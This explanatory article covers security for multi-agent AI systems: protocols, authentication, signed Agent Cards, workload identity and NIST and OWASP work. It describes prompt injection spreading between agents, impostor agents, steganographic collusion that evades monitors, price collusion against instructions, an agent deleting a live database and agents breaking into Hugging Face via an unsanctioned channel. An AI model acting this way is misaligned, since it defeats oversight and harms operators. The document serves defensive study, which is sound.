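# Security of communication among AI agents

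## What does it mean to secure communication among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any software the model can use, such as a database, an email account or a payment service. Companies increasingly run several agents at once, and these agents give one another tasks, documents and permission to act. Securing their communication means making sure that messages come from the agents they appear to come from, that no agent can do more than its job requires, and that someone finds out and can step in when an agent goes wrong.

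There is no agreed technical definition of an agent, and *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) argues that security work does not need one. A definition based on behaviour (planning, acting, remembering) would include a program that learns to play Atari games, which presents quite different risks. The paper instead roughly describes an agent as a system of connected parts, at least one of them a language model, that works towards goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. An analyst can then examine each part and connection separately.

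A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share files, memory or tools. A message is anything one agent sends another, usually ordinary prose, sometimes with files or structured data attached. When an agent gives part of its task to another agent, the second agent is called a sub-agent.

Suppose a company buys components from outside suppliers. Its purchasing agent can look up stock, place orders and request payments. Invoices arrive in many formats, so the purchasing agent passes them to a reading sub-agent, which returns the amounts, dates and account numbers. The purchasing agent also negotiates price and delivery with the supplier's agent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google Cloud and PayPal are already building a similar system, in which shopping agents and merchants' agents deal with each other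 from product search through pricing to delivery.

Agents usually work together in one of three arrangements, and the purchasing agent could take part in all of them. It directs the reading sub-agent, which reports back to it. It might also exchange messages with the company's warehouse and budget agents as an equal. And it deals with the supplier's agent, which works for someone else and seeks a higher price. Real products mix these arrangements. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent divides work among several others, which research, debug and build in parallel while coordinating among themselves.

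The security of an arrangement depends most on who controls the two ends. The company can inspect, limit or switch off its own reading sub-agent, but not the supplier's agent. Nichols and colleagues suggested several nested trust boundaries: between an agent and its sub-agents, around all the agents a user controls, and against unknown agents outside.

### What the protocols carry

Two open protocols, or published rules for the form and order of messages, are widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connection for every data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). An MCP server offers functions the model can run, data it can read, and ready-made prompts. The purchasing agent might use MCP to query the stock database. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google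 launched in April 2025, connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects. An Agent Card is a public file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. A Task is a unit of work with a state, such as working, completed or failed. A Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. The purchasing agent would read the supplier's card, open a task for a quotation, exchange messages about the terms and receive the quotation as an artifact.

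Both protocols have spread quickly. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and in August 2026 it joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body for open agent standards.

Using either protocol does not by itself make agents secure. The Model Context Protocol specification requires an application to get the user's explicit consent before it runs any tool, but says the protocol itself cannot enforce this, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application. A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. As Ghumare put it, a client gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, and never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The company in the example therefore cannot check how the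 supplier's agent works, and has to rely on evidence of who that agent is and on controls at its own end.

Agents had their own languages long before language models existed. KQML, which came from a US defence research programme in the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA-ACL labelled each message with a defined act, such as asking a question, and relied on a vocabulary that both sides shared. Today's agents can instead write to each other in prose.

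### A guard at the door

Much of the thinking about how to protect this kind of traffic is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Until then, security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a harder case, a malicious user with a legitimate account. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

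Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell computer of the period did not meet these conditions. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user. Even if the operating system is counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

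An enforcement point applies the same idea to agents. It is ordinary software, outside the model, that allows or refuses each action. Suppose the purchasing agent's model produces a request to pay a supplier $40,000. The enforcement point checks whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether the sum is under the limit. If either check fails, it refuses the payment, whatever reasons the model gives. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such checks easier, since each request now names the tool to be used in a header that a gateway can read. By Anderson's standard, the language model could not act as its own enforcement point. If 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, so are billions of parameters, and anyone who can write to the model has some chance of influencing it.

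Three years after Anderson's work, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described a model that still applies: a wall around whatever needs protecting, with a door and a guard. The guard makes two checks. Authentication is checking who or what is making a request, and authorisation is deciding whether that party may do what it asks. In practice the guard asks for a credential, a secret or signed token that the system accepts as proof of identity or permission. The two checks are easy to confuse, but passing one does not mean passing the other. For example, a message may really come from the supplier's agent, but that agent may not be allowed to change the account to which the company sends its payments.

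Saltzer and Schroeder also drew up eight design principles. The best known is least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The reading sub-agent only needs to open invoices and return what it finds, so it should not be able to place orders or send email. It could still return a wrong account number, which could be expensive, but least privilege limits what else can go wrong. Another principle is to start from no access and grant permissions one by one. If the designers forget to grant a permission, a legitimate request fails and someone complains, whereas if they start from full access and forget to forbid something, the gap may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

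The reference monitor relied on the system having already identified every user and protected the lines between user and machine, and left open how to do so. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, was particularly concerned about networks, where computers accepted each other's messages "on the questionable basis that the other computer has a high security reliability". A malicious user who gained control of one machine might compromise the entire network, and the danger was hard to see because the interaction between linked computers appeared safe. The panel behind the study had no solution and recommended more research. Much the same concern applies to AI agents that accept each other's messages.

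### When data can act as instructions

Engineers have since become good at protecting the channel that carries messages. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* lists six principles for communication among agents, which it takes from a software consultancy: authentication, authorisation, encryption, audit logs, data integrity (nobody has altered the message in transit) and zero trust (no party is trusted merely for being on the internal network). All six are worth having, but a message that is encrypted, unaltered and from the agent it names can still do damage if its words lead the receiving model to act harmfully.

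Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In a simple example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The system may then follow the line instead of reading it as part of the document.

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) placed prompt injection in an old family of flaws caused by mixing data with commands. Another is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field where the program expects data such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explained. These queries keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database cannot interpret the input as an instruction.

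Language models have no such partition between instructions and data. The company's standing orders, the employee's request and the supplier's invoice all reach the model as a single run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can screen inputs for suspicious passages, train models to give priority to genuine instructions, or mark which parts are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, described all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". In a statement quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency said it was very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about present models, not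 a proof, and the agency also called the search for mitigations a vibrant area of research. Still, a designer who counts on a complete fix is taking a large risk.

The agency advised thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. Suppose a line in an invoice leads the purchasing agent to request a payment. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, because the request comes from the right agent, with a valid credential, and is one the agent is allowed to make. But the request originated with whoever wrote the invoice. Anderson's mechanism limits a program to what the user it runs for is allowed to do, and here the enforcement point cannot reliably determine whom the agent is acting for.

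Communication among agents makes this worse. Agents delegate by sending each other instructions, so they cannot simply ignore instructions in their messages. A reading sub-agent that ignored every request in its input would never read an invoice. Software also cannot separate acceptable requests from the rest by their form. When the supplier's agent writes "please confirm by Friday to keep this price", the sentence is at once a fact about the offer, a fair request and a bit of pressure. A parameterised query works because the programmer decides in advance which part is the command, which nobody can do in a negotiation.

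### What a framework has to supply

A framework for securing this traffic has to provide five things, which build on one another. Identity comes first, because a permission check is of little use if the system doesn't know who is asking. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise concluded that checking every access, one of their design principles, requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. How agents from companies that have never dealt with each other might prove who they are is a separate problem.

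Each agent should also have only the permissions its task needs, and should not be able to give a sub-agent permissions that the agent itself lacks.

Since an agent can misuse even a narrow permission, the framework also needs people, rules or other models to monitor what agents send and do. This monitoring depends on reliable records. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that designers seldom relied on recording break-ins as a substitute for preventing them, because a clever intruder could erase the traces. More recently, Nichols and colleagues warned that the logs an agent writes about itself may not match what it did, so it makes sense to keep the records somewhere the agent cannot edit them.

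Monitors that look for signs of known attacks can miss new ones, so the framework also needs early warning. An attack that works on one company's purchasing agent may well work on another's, so the second company would benefit from hearing about it before being targeted.

Last, there has to be a way to withdraw access or cancel a task that is already under way. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that withdrawing access is awkward even with human users. If the owner of a file withdraws someone's access in the middle of a job, the work may suffer badly, but if the owner lets the person finish, sensitive data may leak. With agents, several may be working on the job by then. The purchasing agent can ask to cancel a task it has given to the supplier's agent, which can reply with A2A's "cancelled" state. But the company sees only the state that the supplier's agent reports, so it cannot confirm from the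 protocol alone that the work has ended.

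## What can go wrong when agents talk to one another?

The purchasing agent receives messages from its own sub-agent, from the company's other agents, such as the warehouse agent, and from a supplier's agent that the company cannot inspect. Problems can come from any of them, and the right defence depends a good deal on where the problem started.

### Outsiders and compromised colleagues

An outsider might set up an agent with almost the same name and description as the supplier's, so that the purchasing agent picks the wrong one. Both A2A and MCP are vulnerable to this, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025; revised April 2026). Both also allow a bait and switch, in which a tool or agent behaves well until others rely on it, and then someone quietly changes what it does. Instructions hidden in an Agent Card may also get through, because the receiving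 agent usually trusts the card.

Someone who can tamper with the connection could change the account number in a genuine invoice, or record an order and send it again so that the company pays for the same parts twice. Schroeder de Witt also warns of downgrade attacks, which push both sides into an older, weaker version of their protocol. Engineers know how to stop all of these attacks, mainly by signing and numbering messages and refusing outdated protocol versions. A2A has features for secure communication, but each developer has to implement them correctly.

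*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats attackers who control shared infrastructure as a separate group. An intruder who controls the software that routes messages, or the memory that agents share, does not need to take over any individual agent.

A compromised agent is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker takes over the warehouse agent and makes it report that a part is running out. The report passes every check, as did the payment request that began with a line in an invoice, so the purchasing agent orders parts that nobody needs.

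The company might respond by having several agents vote. Research on networks in which some computers may fail or send false messages has established a well-known limit on this approach. If *f* out of *n* members are hostile, the classical guarantee of a sound joint decision requires *f* < *n*/3, so seven agents can tolerate two hostile members but not three. Yang and colleagues point out that such a limit means little unless someone knows who the members are. If agents can create other agents during a task, *n* changes, and an attacker may be able to add voters. Voting is also less reliable if the voters are not independent. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same doctored price list will probably agree, even if none of them is hostile.

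### Instructions and permissions that travel

An instruction hidden in an invoice may at first mislead only the sub-agent that reads it, which has few permissions. But that sub-agent reports to the purchasing agent, which has more reason to trust it than a stranger's invoice. If the sub-agent's summary repeats the instruction, the purchasing agent receives it from a trusted source. Experimenters have made instructions spread through groups of agents in much the same way. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside content passes through several honest agents until it reaches one that can send email or run code. Each step looks fine by itself, because the document was allowed in, the intermediate task was reasonable, and the last agent took its orders from another legitimate agent. Someone has to trace the request back to its origin to see the problem.

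Deleting an invoice that contains a malicious instruction may not stop the attack, because an agent may have already copied the instruction into a shared memory or a plan, where another agent may read it later. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery from such attacks less directly than they test prevention.

Permissions can accumulate along the same route. The reading sub-agent can open invoices, the purchasing agent can request payments, and a finance agent can make them. The author of an invoice has no right to move the company's money, but a request that starts in an invoice may gain that power step by step, even though each agent stays within its own permissions. Along the way, the agents lose track of where the request came from, what it was for and how far the original permission extended.

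### Agents that work together against their operators

A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent ought to bargain. But if both companies reward their agents for closing deals quickly, the two might develop a habit of agreeing too easily, which neither company wants.

Agents might also coordinate in secret through steganography, which means hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary, for instance through small choices of wording. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt describes, language models with no training in steganography exchanged hidden messages while equally capable models monitored them. Larger models did it better. If two agents share a secret key, their hidden messages can be statistically impossible to tell from normal text. A monitor that reads every message may therefore catch clumsy attempts but cannot rule out collusion.

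### Safe one by one, unsafe together

Schroeder de Witt's central argument is that some dangers arise only when agents interact, so a company could test each agent separately, find them all safe, and still have an unsafe system. Suppose a contracts agent can read confidential agreements but cannot send anything outside the company, while a negotiating agent can write to suppliers but cannot open contracts. Neither agent can leak a contract on its own. But if the contracts agent gives the negotiating agent a summary, the negotiating agent can pass confidential terms to a supplier, even with no attacker involved and both agents acting within their permissions.

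Information can also leak in pieces. A supplier might ask a company's warehouse agent how many parts are left, and its scheduling agent when the next production run begins. Each answer may be harmless alone, but the supplier can combine them to work out how badly the company needs the parts.

In a 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to get language models to write insecure code. They used Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that was less likely to refuse. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the success rate rose to 43%. This is an imperfect example of safe agents becoming unsafe together, because the version of Llama 2 they used already had its safeguards broken, and somebody had to divide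 up the work with harm in mind. The experiment mainly shows that people can exploit a model's skills even if it refuses harmful requests.

A 2026 simulation by Syrnikov and colleagues fits the argument better because it involved no attacker. Their agents competed in a Cournot market, an economic model in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price depends on the total. If all the firms produce less, customers pay higher prices. The agents converged on collusive prices even though their instructions prohibited it, and the prohibition had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when separate software applied a published set of rules and penalised violations. If the company's suppliers used such agents, it might pay inflated prices even though nobody had hacked an agent and every supplier had forbidden collusion.

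Interaction among agents does not always increase risk. Schroeder de Witt allows that a group of agents might be more robust than a single agent if its members can make up for one another's failures. Yang and colleagues found that the same arrangement of agents may raise or lower risk, depending on the models, their roles and what needs protecting.

### What defences cost

Schroeder de Witt identifies two trade-offs. Security can make a system less useful, and one kind of security can get in the way of another.

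Rewording everything that agents send each other is an obvious defence against hidden messages, but it can make the agents worse at their work. Schroeder de Witt reports a test of this on ChatDev, a system in which agents play the members of a software team. The agents tried to write five simple games, ten times each. Without rewording, they fully succeeded in 15 of the 50 attempts. With rewording they succeeded in 4, and with a more careful version that took account of context, they succeeded in 3. Even the more careful version left some room for hidden messages.

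Defenses do not always make an agent much less useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues protected a travel-planning agent with three filters, which put outside requests into a fixed format, withheld private data that the task did not need, and checked each proposed action. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero, while the agent could still carry out complicated plans. But the researchers could build these filters from simulated conversations about one kind of task, where it is fairly clear what a travel agent needs to know about a customer. It is much less clear what a purchasing agent should reveal in a negotiation.

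A measure that improves one kind of security can weaken another, and this is easy to overlook. Many proposals for telling real agents from impostors would give each agent a cryptographic key that others can look up. Colluding agents could use the same keys to confirm they are exchanging hidden messages with each other and not with an investigator. This is a weak reason to omit the keys, because a scheme published in 2026 lets agents covertly agree on a secret key without them. Omitting them would expose honest agents to impostors without stopping dishonest agents from communicating secretly.

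Monitoring conflicts with privacy. A company may want to record every message to catch a compromised agent, but the record will then contain its prices, contracts and customers' details. Yang and colleagues note that central oversight can reveal more of an attack but also puts sensitive data and control in one place. An intruder who got into the monitoring system could do more damage than one who took over a single agent.

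### The OWASP list and the cases behind it

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) reported more than 100 contributors and described the list as globally peer-reviewed. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who helped lead the work, reported in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that it drew thousands of comments and that its review board included members from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Several board members worked for companies that sell AI or security products. The list reflects the risks these specialists consider most serious, which may not be the most common.

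The table gives all ten entries, with definitions adapted from Sotiropoulos and colleagues and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| Entry | What it means | Case named by Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
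| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, prompt, plug-in or agent alters behaviour or exposes data | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code without proper isolation or review | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Hostile material in an agent's memory affects what it does later | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Unauthenticated or unprotected messages allow impersonation or injection | None |
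| Cascading failures | Errors in one agent spread through connected agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Someone uses people's excessive trust in an agent to manipulate them or obtain sensitive information | None |
| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while appearing legitimate | Replit |

Insecure inter-agent communication covers the impostors and altered messages described above. Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. According to OWASP, as reported by SC Media, a small initial defect grows until it affects the whole system, and may spread between customers of a shared service faster than people can follow. If the reading sub-agent misreads 1,000 parts as 10,000, the purchasing agent may order that many, the budget agent may cut other spending to pay for them, and the warehouse agent may clear out useful stock to make room.

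Schroeder de Witt includes a small experiment on how errors build up. Researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to today's agents, but any chain of summaries can lose facts in the same way. Financial markets provide a real precedent with simpler software. In May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms are widely thought to have contributed to the crash, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

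The rogue agents entry covers both agents that do harm because an intruder controls them and agents that do harm because of their own training or instructions. Shutting out intruders helps only with the first kind, so a company that finds an agent misbehaving needs to work out the cause.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of the list that "These are not theoretical risks" and named a case for six entries, but none for insecure inter-agent communication or cascading failures. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database, but it was working for a person, not with other agents. Researchers have also found flaws in released software, including two in Anthropic's MCP server for files that let an agent escape the area meant to contain it.

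There is less evidence of agents conspiring. In April 2026 Schroeder de Witt still listed covert collusion and coordinated evasion of oversight among threats not yet widely exploited. Three months later, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation used an unsanctioned message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so this kind of coordination has now done damage outside an experiment. The evidence described here for steganography and price-fixing is still experimental, and Yang and colleagues caution that failures in the laboratory may not be common in deployed systems.

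### How much of this is new?

Most of these are arguably familiar faults in networks and access control. *ASI07*, an online guide to the OWASP entry on communication, describes trust in messages between components as a problem that software engineers solved decades ago and AI engineers are now rediscovering. In a well-designed system of ordinary programs, each service authenticates its callers, validates what they send and encrypts the traffic. According to the guide, most multi-agent systems do none of this. Schroeder de Witt cites research on replayed messages going back to 1978, and computer worms spread long before language models existed.

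Research on agents gives the sceptic some further support. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied attacks that could also work against a single agent, but only six compared the multi-agent and single-agent cases. The other 15 showed that an attack succeeded, but not that having several agents made any difference.

Yang and colleagues classify failures by what interaction between agents contributes to them. If a hidden line in an invoice would mislead a single agent just as badly, the failure is inherited. If other agents pass the line to someone who can make payments, interaction has amplified the failure. Some failures arise only in combination, as when an agent joins two harmless pieces of text into a harmful instruction. Others, such as collusion or a rigged vote, are impossible with only one agent.

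The sceptic's case is strongest for inherited failures and weakest for those that need several agents. At least one study of combined text fragments tested the fragments both separately and together, which is the comparison needed to assess that case. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) suggests another way that dividing up work could weaken security. When one agent plans, another acts and a third reviews, responsibility for noticing danger may also be split. The acting agent may see only one innocent-looking step, while the reviewer may see the danger but have power only to advise. The paper treated this as a hypothesis to test. Encryption and access lists would not address the problem, because every agent has permission to do its part.

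This evidence supports starting with authentication, input checks and narrow permissions, which are long-established measures that many builders of agents have apparently not applied. But these measures would not have prevented the collusive pricing in Syrnikov's simulation, where every agent was genuine and none needed to exceed its permissions.

Hardly anyone has tested what happens when agents meet as strangers. The group of agents was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, and the other two let agents create new ones only under a single administrator. There is least evidence about encounters like the purchasing agent's first contact with a new supplier. Yet companies already want agents to deal with outsiders, and governments have begun to plan for it. In August 2026 Australia's industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid,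 O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which includes a framework for using agents across organisational boundaries.

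## How can one agent know which agent it is dealing with?

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a message from "the supplier's agent". That name could refer to the language model behind the agent, the copy of it that is running, the company that operates it, or the person it is working for. Knowing the model helps very little, because agents from many competing suppliers may run on the same one. For an order, the company that operates the agent usually matters most, because the contract is with a company.

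The OpenID Foundation is a non-profit that maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites and apps. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information*, sent to the US standards agency in March 2026, distinguished at least five identities in an agent system.

| Identity | What it refers to | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The software | The current version of the purchasing program |
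| Instance | One running copy of it | The copy that started at 9:14 this morning |
| Context | The instructions and other text that shape its behaviour | The company's standing orders, including the payment limit |
| Holder | Whoever holds the credential | The purchasing agent |
| Subject | The person or organisation it acts for | The employee who asked for the parts |

A log needs to record which copy of an agent acted, what standing instructions it had, and who requested the action, because a problem with each requires a different repair. Suppose a company runs twenty copies of a purchasing agent, and one order turns out to be fraudulent. If only one copy read a doctored invoice, staff can stop that copy and leave the other nineteen working. If the fraud resulted from a change to the standing instructions on Monday, every order since then is suspect. If an employee deliberately requested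 the fraudulent order, the software may be fine. Staff can't distinguish these cases if the log records only "purchasing agent".

Context is the hardest of the five to record. Two agents with the same model and different instructions can behave very differently, and the foundation found no standard way to represent the difference. It is also unsettled whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. Even the subject can be unclear, for instance when an agent serves a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions.

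### When an agent borrows a person's login

Many logs cannot distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. People often give an agent their password, or let it work in a browser where they are already logged in. The OpenID Foundation called this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. The logs attribute everything the agent does to that person, so if a prompt injection leads the agent to send out a confidential file, they list the person as the sender.

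The foundation's members reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants use partners' logins to go through documents and email for mergers, and that insurers' agents were deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response gives no names or figures, so these reports show that agents are using people's logins for sensitive work, but not how common this is. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, described credential sharing as common, based on public comments and conversations with companies.

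Investigators can probably sometimes tell afterwards whether the person or the agent was responsible, although the foundation says they cannot. The model provider may have its own records, and a person typing is unlikely to open 300 files in a minute. But a company that has to rely on such clues will sometimes guess wrong.

Shared logins also make the employee's account harder to protect. Software that detects the use of stolen passwords relies on each account having one user with fairly steady habits. An agent that makes thousands of requests at three in the morning looks like an intruder, and once staff learn to ignore this activity, they may miss a real intruder. The company cannot block the agent without locking out the employee.

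The foundation's main recommendation is to give every agent its own credentials, verifiably linked to both the agent's software and the person or organisation it works for. Each log entry should identify the agent, whoever authorised it, the specific permission granted and the circumstances of the action. For temporary permissions, the log should also show who issued them, what they covered, when they were valid and whether the enforcement point allowed the action.

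Companies mostly know that sharing logins is bad practice, but they are in a hurry. Identity teams reported having only days to connect an agent to company systems. The quickest way is often an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so it does not prove who sent the request. NIST noted that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Sometimes companies have no alternative. Direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys in March 2026, according to the foundation.

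### What an Agent Card can prove

Even an agent with its own credentials needs a way to learn about an unfamiliar agent. In A2A, the purchasing agent starts by downloading the supplier's Agent Card, usually from a standard location on the supplier's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts messages, the protocol features it supports, the kinds of input and output it handles, and a list of its skills. A card may also name the company that provides the agent, list the ways a caller can authenticate, and carry one or more signatures.

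Signing a card is optional, and so is checking the signature. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes these as independent settings, so a developer can publish signed cards and still accept unsigned ones. Someone who alters an unsigned card can send the purchasing agent to a different address or remove the requirement to authenticate. An encrypted connection protects the card only while it travels from the website, but a signature stays with the card and can reveal tampering even if the card comes from a catalogue or a saved copy.

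A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The supplier keeps a private key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.

A2A 1.0, the 2026 version of the protocol, specifies how to sign a card, as Ghumare explained in a guide for developers. The main difficulty is that software can write the same card in many ways, such as putting the name before or after the version, or adding a space. A signature covers the exact characters, so even an extra space would invalidate it. The supplier's software therefore leaves out the signature block and puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It then signs the result and attaches the signature, with a label for the key and often an address where others can find the public key.

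The purchasing agent's software sets the signature aside, puts the rest of the card into the same standard form, finds the public key with the right label and uses that key to check the signature. If anyone has changed an address or a skill since the supplier signed the card, the check fails and the software should reject the card. Ordinary software should do all this before any of the card's text reaches the model.

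A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact card, but not whose key it is. An impostor can create a new pair of keys, sign a card in the supplier's name and link to the new public key, and the check will succeed. The purchasing agent needs an independent reason to connect the key with the supplier. For example, the two companies might have exchanged keys when they signed their contract. Even then, as Ghumare pointed out, the buyer still has to decide whether to trust that company with the work.

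The signature does not make the card's contents true or safe either. A supplier can sign a card that lists skills its agent does not have, or a description that contains a prompt injection. Ghumare therefore advised developers to treat the card as untrusted input. The signature also does not prevent a bait and switch, because the supplier can replace the model or its instructions without changing the card.

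The card describes only the agent that receives the work, so the supplier's agent has to identify the purchasing agent by the credential it presents, using one of the methods listed on the card.

The OpenID Foundation suggested chains of signed statements for companies that have never exchanged keys. A trade association might sign a statement that a key belongs to a supplier, and the supplier might sign one for its agent's key. A buyer that already trusts the association could check the whole chain automatically. If any link failed, the software should refuse the connection and not silently fall back on an old key or a manual list.

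The foundation has a stake in the proposal because it publishes its own standard for this, OpenID Federation. It cited cable modems as evidence that such schemes can work on a large scale. Manufacturers and network operators issue certificates for the modems, and operators can withdraw keys across an entire network. This is good evidence that companies can manage keys for huge numbers of devices, but weaker evidence about trust in agents, because a modem runs approved software and does much the same thing every day, while an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read.

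### How a machine vouches for a program

Identity is easier to establish inside one company, because the company controls the machines its agents run on. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for giving identities to workloads, or running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements them. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) named the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

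The two address an awkward circularity. A program needs a secret to prove what it is, but it should not receive the secret until it has proved what it is. Developers often get round this by leaving a password in a file, where others may find it. With SPIRE, the machine vouches for the program instead:

1. Staff register the purchasing agent in advance. They give it a name, which looks like a web address, and describe how to recognise it, for example by the user account it runs under or the software package it started from.
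2. A small helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. It might use a document from the cloud provider or a security chip. SPIRE calls this helper an "agent", though it contains no language model.
3. When the purchasing agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. It does not need a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system about the program that made the request, and compares the answer with the registered description.
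5. If they match, the purchasing agent receives a private key and a certificate that carries its name and the server's signature. The certificate lasts an hour by default.
6. The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one expires, unless staff have removed the registration.

When the purchasing agent contacts the warehouse agent, the two can exchange certificates, and each can prove that it has the private key that matches its certificate. A thief who copied one agent's key and certificate could use them only until the certificate expired. Members of the OpenID Foundation had seen companies store agent tokens that lasted four months, but the foundation recommended that tokens for most agent tasks expire within minutes.

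SPIRE identifies a program by where and how it runs, so it does not record some of the five identities. Copies that match the same description normally share a name, so the company needs further records to tell its twenty purchasing agents apart. The helper does not examine an agent's instructions either, so a purchasing agent misled by an invoice will still receive its next certificate on time. An intruder who takes full control of a machine may be able to make it misidentify a program.

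The method is also poorly suited to agents that employees run on their laptops under their own accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo warned that these local agents can impersonate the user and make it hard to keep a central record of which agents exist. They suggested running such agents in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access.

### What NIST has proposed

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to find out whether existing identity standards could solve these problems for agents. They proposed a demonstration project covering five areas. Identification would let a company's systems tell agents from people. Authorisation would manage each agent's rights. Delegation would link an agent to a particular user, so that someone remains accountable for what it does. Logging would link each action to the agent that took it. Data-flow tracking would record where prompts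 and other inputs came from. An enforcement point could then treat a payment differently if the request began in a stranger's invoice rather than with an employee.

Much of the paper consists of open questions. Should an agent's identity last for a single task or be permanent? Should it depend on particular hardware, or on the organisation that runs the agent? How can a company apply least privilege to a program when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do? *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk in November, says that NIST received over 600 formal responses. At that point the demonstration was still planned.

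In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argued that most of the trouble comes from old mistakes. They criticised shared logins, permanent keys, local user accounts, overly broad access and too much reliance on people approving each step. Like the OpenID Foundation, they wanted each agent to have its own credentials, and they thought companies could begin with existing standards, including SPIFFE and tokens that software binds to their holder. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which covers design principles. In September, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which apply to online services generally.

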